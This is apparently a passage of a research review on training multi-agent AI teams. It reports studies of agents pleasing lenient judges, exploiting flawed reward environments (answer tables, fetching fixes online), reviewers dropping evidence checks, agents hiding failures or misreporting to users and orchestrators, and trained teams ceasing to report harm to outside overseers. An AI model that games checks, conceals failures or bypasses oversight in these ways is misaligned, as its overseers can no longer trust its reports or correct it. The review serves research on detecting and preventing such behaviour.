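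The judge's explanations suggest why it scored faulty code too highly. It gave 0.8 to a program that failed every test, partly because the agents had improved their code through "discussion and peer review". It also gave 0.8 to a function for counting how often a phrase appears in a text that missed overlapping matches. Across all 1,000 test attempts, the judge gave at least 0.5 to about four in five failing programs and less than 0.5 to very few working ones. An agent could therefore submit code that merely looked right with little risk of a low score.

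Part of the gap reflects this general leniency. Failing programs scored 0.61 on average and working ones 0.73. At those averages, the judge's average score would exceed the solve rate by 0.17 for a team that solves 50% of its problems and by 0.08 for one that solves 60%, even if the two teams were equally persuasive. The gap differs by 0.22 between shared and counterfactual credit, and about 0.09 of that difference may come simply from solving more problems.

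The figures hardly support Park's claim that the effect of the credit rule grows with training. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with per-agent grades, so the difference between the two rules barely changed. Over the same period, no version's pass rate on new problems improved. Park takes this as a sign that the later training taught the agents to please the judge, but overfitting to the 200 training problems could have had the same result.

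A text classifier predicted from the chat alone whether the judge would give too high a reward, with 67% to 74% accuracy. But it was about as accurate for the single agent and the counterfactual team as for the other two, so it probably detected what this judge overrates, not what agents learned from a particular credit rule. An apparent difference between chats the agents believed were private and chats they knew were monitored disappeared with more training and more runs.

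It is also unclear why counterfactual credit worked. It still rewards an agent for raising the judge's score, even by misleading the judge. Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies the team's advantage. Taken literally, this would reinforce an agent's behaviour when it makes a below-average attempt even worse, because its credit and the team's advantage are both negative and their product is positive. The wording may be loose, but a replication should settle the point before developers rely on the rule.

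This was a small project with one pair of models and one type of task. The judge was also outside the team, whereas an orchestrator has to use its subagents' work and so may discover that their code fails when run.

### Better judges, other families and longer messages

Both of Park's models came from the Llama family. Zhang warns that when the judge and agents share a family, they can drift together until the judge's scores mean little. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that scores can lose their meaning even when the judge doesn't change. That study used a single model that answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers.

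Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the original model as a fixed judge, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before this training and 89% of those from after it, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known right answers, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

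Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then overestimates accuracy by

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, so the judge can be most wrong on tasks that the agents usually get wrong. Zhou made the problems harder by having the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, it was right about 80% of the time and the gap was around 0.1. Amplify-and-distill is meant for difficult questions, where the gap could be large.

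Using judges from several model families helped but did not solve the problem. When Zhou required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all to accept an answer, they still passed 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Training directly against all three judges did not solve the problem either.

In another set of experiments, a judge from the same family as the model being trained was the hardest to mislead. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems against various fixed judges. The table shows how often three judges of similar size accepted wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

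| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

The Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Across Wang's 12 combinations of model and judge, better judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. This suggests a judge's skill matters more than its family, although 12 combinations are too few to rule out other explanations. It also suggests Park's judge may have been easy to please mainly because it could hardly tell working code from failing code, rather than because it was smaller than the agents.

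None of the judges raised a model's average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. As a control, Wang trained the models on the right answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore can't be the only reason the smaller model did not improve more.

Even much stronger judges can be misled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before scoring produced better models than judges that score immediately. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also learned patterns that misled far larger models, including GPT-4.1.

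Agents can please a judge with the form of a message as well as its content. Zhang reports that when a judge scores individual messages, agents learn to make them longer to collect partial credit. One remedy is to reward the outcome of a discussion instead of the messages in it. A length penalty would also discourage padding, but it wouldn't catch the mistakes in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. The wrong answers accepted in Zhou's experiments became shorter on average after training, and the misleading answers in one of Wang's tests were about as long as the rest.

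An agent can score higher just by matching its judge's phrasing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a defect-finding agent whose score rose this way while its precision didn't change. Avalon-M1 may face a similar risk, since Zarov and colleagues used GLM-5.2 both to generate its supervised examples and to grade tasks with written scoring rubrics. A model trained on another model's writing may start out with habits that the other model favours.

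The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write its own answer before using the one it had to assess. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that does this honestly and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. But the judge needs to be able to solve the problem. In amplify-and-distill, it might solve small subquestions, but not the hard question at the top.

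### When a program checks the outcome

If a program checks the team's final answer, a subagent gains from a polished mistake only if the program also misses it. Suppose the team in the earlier example succeeds only when the subagent's report is right and the orchestrator accepts it, and the orchestrator accepts reports at the same rates as the judge. The team then succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.85) if the subagent checks and 47.5% (0.5 × 0.95) if it polishes, so checking earns more outcome reward.

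The same reward also encourages the subagent to polish a report it has checked, since polishing raises the success rate to 76%. This is useful as long as the report is right. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the orchestrator accepted the report for good reasons, so it can also teach the orchestrator to stop asking for evidence.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. In each of ten episodes, the copies solved separate tasks and then reviewed each other's work. The rules allowed a reviewer to accept only after reading the other agent's complete work log. In the main version of the game, messages were too short to carry the log, so reviewers were permitted only to reject.

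After each verdict, the environment showed the reviewer whether the work was right. The work was right about 87% of the time, so a reviewer that followed the rule usually learned that its verdict was wrong. If p is the probability that the work is right, accepting earned 10p on average and rejecting earned 10(1 − p). Accepting without evidence therefore earned more whenever p was above one half.

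The agents' weights didn't change during these games, but the agents kept notes from one episode to the next. After being told that a rejection was wrong, they often wrote that they should relax the rule, and then did so. Both agents accepted unchecked work in 65% of episodes, although neither did in the first one.

An extra penalty for accepting bad work seems like an obvious solution. Suppose that a verdict earns +1 if it matches the truth and −1 if it doesn't, with a further penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Rejecting without evidence is the better choice only if

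λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the penalty must be more than about 11 times the ordinary reward, and the required penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. So an orchestrator has less reason to check its subagents' work as they get better. Checking less is reasonable if only the average result matters, but it leaves rare mistakes undetected.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents on whether they had evidence for a verdict:

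| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

They also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. After training, both agents accepted unchecked work in only 1% of episodes, and task success was almost unchanged, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent still mostly followed the rule, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The trained model had not learned to reject everything, since it still accepted about 92% of the time when the log could be sent and had arrived.

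These agents were peers, but an orchestrator that usually receives correct reports from its subagents has much the same incentive. The remedy needs a program that can confirm the evidence arrived, and a known correct answer to score the verdict once it has. On a question nobody can answer, a developer could use only the part of this reward that depends on whether the agent had evidence.

### What Avalon-M1 exploited

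The checking program can also be wrong, and the whole team can then earn reward from its mistakes. Zarov and colleagues audited Avalon-M1's 147 training environments every one to three days, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They made 305 fixes in 114 environments. Some dealt with crashes and broken tasks, but many closed ways to earn reward without doing the work. One environment can appear in several rows of the table.

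| Problem | Environments fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 | Feedback listed the hidden tests by name |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 | A graphics driver that always reported failure beat the best honest one |
| The program passed the work to an existing tool | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust ran a Python server |
| The agents could find the solution elsewhere | 14 | The project's history contained the fix |
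| The reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour | 11 | The reward rose with the number of tool calls |
| The program contained a table of answers | 2 | A compiler recognised the test programs and printed stored results |

In the compiler task, the graders changed names and spacing in the test programs to catch stored answers, so one agent built a table of stored answers that ignored names and spacing. It recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. In an environment for running WebAssembly programs, printing "error" for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest solution, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

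When the researchers blocked one shortcut, the agents often found another. After they removed later versions of the code from a set of software-repair tasks, the agents downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

The more lasting fixes addressed the requirement itself. When agents had to write a program from scratch, the graders inspected the source and the build before running anything. They also generated new test cases for each build and adjusted scores so that constant or empty answers earned almost nothing.

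These counts show how many environments had a problem, not how often Avalon-M1 exploited it. Zarov and colleagues' audit also doesn't compare organisations with single agents, so it can't show whether teams find more of these flaws. But shared credit could help cheating spread, because it also rewards a reviewer that lets the cheating pass.

When a program checks the outcome, the outcome reward can protect amplify-and-distill from proxy-pleasing only as far as the check is correct. Zarov and colleagues first discovered many of the flaws in these programs by watching the agents exploit them.

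### When the orchestrator earns a bonus

An orchestrator that gets a bonus for parallelism can raise its reward by starting subagents that do nothing useful, so the Kimi Team lowers such bonuses to zero during training. None of the methods that Zhang collected adjusts the size of its bonuses automatically.

Agents can exploit rewards for using tools in the same way. If every successful call earns a reward, agents make redundant calls. Some methods therefore reward tool use only when it contributes to a good final result.

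Giving delegation bonuses only after success would help, but not always enough. In the earlier illustration of PARL, an orchestrator working alone was right 60% of the time, and one with ten pointless subagents was right 40% of the time but collected bonuses of 0.6. Under this rule, the second orchestrator's average reward falls from 1.0 to 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, which is still more than the 0.60 for working alone. With these success rates, the bonuses have to total less than 0.5 for training to favour the orchestrator that works alone.

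### Agents hide failures before any team training

Some of this behaviour exists before a developer trains a team. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that could not be completed honestly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Each model worked alone and reported to a user. The researchers counted a final report as "upward deception" if it suggested more success than the record of the work supported, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

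When a model couldn't open the file it needed, it gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When a task asked for a document that didn't exist online, the models created a fake version and presented it as the real one 45% of the time. GPT-5 never did so in those tasks, because it labelled its invented files as synthetic. But in similar tasks, where the document existed but the model had no tool for downloading it, GPT-5 left 72.5% of the failures unreported.

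Three models that the researchers studied further concealed failures more often when an assignment required a fixed answer format or included a second task. Dropping the format requirement reduced the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% in one model, from 95% to 72.5% in another and from 87.5% to 52.5% in the third. All three also reported failed downloads more often when no second task followed, although for one of them the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. Orchestrators often ask subagents for a fixed format and several steps, so their assignments may encourage the same behaviour.

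Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in those three models from about 64%, 83% and 78% to 25%, 50% and 30%, respectively. Guo and colleagues suggest that earlier training rewarded answers for seeming helpful and complete, and that models treat a short error message as something to work around. If so, a subagent may already have the habit of concealing problems before team training, which may strengthen or weaken it depending on the reward.

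A model that rarely misleads people in ordinary conditions may do so often when circumstances encourage it. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on matched pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added pressure, an incentive, a conflict between goals or an opportunity to deceive, such as a system that trusts the agent's own account. The table shows how often three of the models gave a misleading account.

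| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, with inducement | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, with inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

Another model did the scoring, but its scores matched people's on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The inducements were only text in the prompt, so the results don't measure the effect of a training reward. Still, they show that a low rate in neutral tests is weak evidence of how a subagent will behave when its orchestrator sets a deadline and reads only its report.

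With inducements present, the models deceived less in programming tasks where they could run tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a larger difference on tau2-bench tasks. Agents' rate of falsely claiming success was 3% where an independent process could verify their actions and 44% to 52% where none could. The tasks differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole difference. The same study found that model judges tended to reward the style of false claims, while simple classifiers trained on the true results could detect them. These findings favour giving an agent team's orchestrator direct access to test results and tool records, so that it doesn't have to rely on a subagent's account.

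### Do subagents mislead the orchestrators they train with?

No published experiment appears to directly measure how often trained subagents mislead a trained orchestrator, or whether training makes this more common. LEAD-RL's labels for harmful reports come close, but they describe the quality of a report, not whether the orchestrator believed it.

The closest direct measurement involves agents that had not been trained to work together. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a go-between agent learned the true values of several targets and reported values to a second agent, which chose first. The go-between could then take whatever remained. It misreported 72 of 128 values (56%), usually by small amounts, such as reporting a 2 as a 1. As a result, the second agent often chose worse targets and left the better ones for the go-between.

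This result shows that a language model can distort reports when it gains from doing so. But the two agents were competing, and a shared reward is meant to remove that conflict. The result is more relevant to teams where each subagent earns its own reward.

Researchers could measure the problem in a cooperative team by disabling a subagent's tool in some attempts, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. They would count how often the subagent's report mentioned the failure and how often the orchestrator relied on a false claim. Repeating this before and after training, with the same orchestrator each time, would show whether training had made the subagent's reports less honest. Running the experiment separately with rewards based on a judge's score and on a checked outcome would show how much the effect depends on the source of the reward.

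## Does a trained team still report problems to people outside it?

A subagent's honest report to its orchestrator stays inside the team. If the whole team is drawn into something harmful, people can step in only if an agent tells them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper, argues that AI agents should be able to report such harm outside the team and that multi-agent systems should let them. The definition of whistleblowing it adopts requires telling an outside body that could fix the problem, so complaining to a teammate doesn't count.

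### Avalon-M1's oversight scenarios

Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in three simulated situations that it had not trained on. They based the simulations on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none of them alerted a person. In the first scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee, and could also report to an independent inspector. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report, and could report to a regulator. In the third, agents controlled by the researchers pressed the others to join a cyberattack, and the others could report to the team running the evaluation.

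The researchers ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 200 of training.

| Scenario | Harmful act | What counts as reporting | Step 50 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control | Runs with a report to the inspector | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | Engineers who also told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
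| Cyberattack | No agent joined in | Runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

For most of training, the agents in the cyberattack scenario considered alerting the evaluation team but didn't do it. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered it in 97% or more of runs, although this fell to 70% by step 200. The agents raised their objections with one another instead. At step 170, one agent wrote in the team's channel that the plan broke the rules and added, "I will not be taking part."

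Thirty runs is a small sample, but the drops from 30 runs with a report to at most two, and from 23 to at most one, are far too large to be due to chance. The researchers had to use a different model for the agents applying the pressure from step 186, but reports had almost disappeared by then. In the whistleblowing scenario, the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The rate in that scenario rose by about 30 points in 20 steps, so testing a single checkpoint could be quite misleading.

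All the checkpoints come from one training run, and the earliest is step 50. Without results from before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether the model started out reporting this often or whether the first 50 steps had already changed its behaviour.

### Does reporting fade because nothing rewards it?

Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "insularity". They suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause.

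The explanation is plausible because Avalon-M1 trained under a time limit, so anything an agent did that didn't raise the score left less time for work that did. An agent could learn to skip anything outside its task, including a message to an inspector.

Two results fit this explanation less well. First, the agents kept refusing harmful acts almost without exception, although nothing in the published training recipe rewarded refusal either. Perhaps they kept refusing because it takes no extra work, whereas reporting does. Second, whistleblowing recovered between steps 170 and 190, although nothing had started to reward reports by then.

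Each agent may also leave the report to someone else. Something similar happened in one of the cooperation games that Zarov and colleagues ran. Eight crew members shared a limited supply of air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive. In 2 of 30 runs at the step-200 checkpoint, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen declined to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out. This had not happened at any earlier checkpoint.

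The game results give little support to the idea that the agents simply became selfish. In the stag hunt and the common-pool game, cooperation fell from its peak when it depended on trust but held up when agents could punish one another.

In a game between two teams, the share of tokens agents spent harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. Agents spent most of the freed tokens on themselves or their own team. A pool that benefited both teams never received more than 1%. Agents therefore favoured their own side over the wider group from the first checkpoint, and training with a shared reward did not correct this.

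### The missing comparison

Zarov and colleagues can't attribute the decline in reporting to team training because they didn't have enough computation to train a model alone on the same tasks for comparison. Reinforcement learning can weaken safety behaviour without a team, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found in single models trained to use search tools. Zarov and colleagues also cite Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who found that single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or gave them alternatives to reporting. A team's message board could be one such alternative.

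A fuller experiment would train one model alone and another in teams, then test each of them both alone and in a group. There are several possible results:

- If both models report less after training, the cause is probably reinforcement learning in general.
- If only the team-trained model reports less, and it does so even when tested alone, team training is the likelier cause.
- If the models report when alone but not in a group, each agent may be leaving it to the others.

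How often agents report problems also depends heavily on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated and checked whether their final reports mentioned it. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Agents told to expect an auditor mentioned it about as often as the rest (31% compared with 29%). A low rate of reporting in a trained team may therefore be due more to the underlying model than to anything the team learned.

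### Teams that behave worse than their members

Agents can behave differently in a group even without being trained as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted teams with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct.

In ten tasks, which Shen and colleagues based on enforcement cases brought by US federal agencies, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. In one of these, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built either a news recommender, where misinformation attracted more views, or a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The researchers ran each consultancy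 task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

A language model scored the proposals against Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The "ethics score" for proposals therefore measures how well the agents kept to their developer's stated standard, which is narrower than ethics in general. The software tasks had direct measures: the share of misinformation recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

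With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher than teams' proposals on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal received a perfect score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People also rated 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72.

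The next table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, also on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though with GPT-4.1 this was because single agents scored as poorly on ethics as teams did. Teams therefore don't necessarily behave worse than their members do alone, but agents that behave well alone may still behave badly as a team.

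The transcripts suggest that one cause is the division of work. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Copies of X in amplify-and-distill could also overlook such concerns, because each sees only its own subquestion. H would have to mention the concern in the subquestion or notice it when combining the answers.

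The other cause is that objections didn't reach the agent writing the final proposal. When some agents refused to take part or raised concerns, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Adding reviewers did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. If a team can exclude agents that object, a report to someone outside may be the only objection that has any effect.

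Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents but did not train the teams. Zarov and colleagues followed a team through training without comparing its reporting with a single agent's, so neither experiment shows whether training widens the gap in reporting between teams and their members.

### Rewarding reports

Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to people outside the team. This reward could become another proxy, with agents learning to file whatever reports earn it.

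*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, an untested proposal on an online forum, would give a model a bonus for pointing out that a training task can be cheated. Its author warns that models might report every task if nobody checked the reports. One suggested check is to have the model submit two nearly identical wrong answers and show that only the one using the flaw passes. Another is to include tasks believed to be secure and penalise models that report them. Avalon-M1's agents could have reported many flaws, since they exploited flaws in many of their training environments.

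Penalties for false alarms bring a problem of their own. Let q be the probability that something is wrong, c the reward for a correct report, f the penalty for a false one and k the cost of reporting. Reporting pays if

q × c > (1 − q) × f + k

If false reports carry no penalty and reports carry no deduction, an agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting everything. If the reward for a correct report (c) and the penalty for a false one (f) are both 1, and the deduction for each report (k) is 0.1, reporting raises the expected reward only when the probability of a problem (q) is above 0.55. If something is wrong in 1% of cases and the agent has no evidence about a particular case, the reward for a correct report would have to exceed 109, with the same penalty and deduction, before reporting raised the expected reward. In that case, 99 of every 100 reports would be false. The reward therefore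 works only if agents can find good evidence and have an incentive to look for it.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive an equivalent condition for an auditor that checks another model's work. They point out that successful deterrence weakens monitoring, because an auditor has less to gain from checking a model that rarely misbehaves. They also warn that several auditors may leave the checking to one another or copy one another's false alarms.

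Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is to keep adjusting the rewards. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one to write code or decline the task and the other to look for bugs. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well the pair was doing. The share of tasks on which the coding model submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards. But the coding model also learned to decline more often. On a separate benchmark, it submitted less wrong code than a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but also solved fewer tasks. They trained each version only once.

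OpenAI has tested a related idea on single models. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", which is rewarded only for honesty about whether the answer met the requirements. They argue that this reward is harder to exploit than the task reward, because admitting a fault is easier than inventing a convincing denial, and an admitted fault is easy for a judge to check. Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

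In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a weak judge scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the confessions became nearly 100% accurate. This is encouraging for amplify-and-distill, where the judge may also be weaker than the model. However, the model was less likely to confess when it had failed because it was confused. Barak and colleagues also caution that a model may be honest only when answering the questions that developers think to ask.

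These confessions concern the model's own work, and reporting a teammate would be harder to reward. Suppose an agent reports a teammate for cheating and the team loses its reward of 1 as a result. If credit is shared, the reporting agent loses 1 too, so a bonus of 0.5 for reporting would leave it worse off than staying silent. Barak and colleagues avoid this problem in single models by letting the model keep its task reward after it confesses. In a team, the same rule would leave the reporting agent better off, but the teammate that cheated would also keep its reward, so training would reinforce the cheating along with the reporting.
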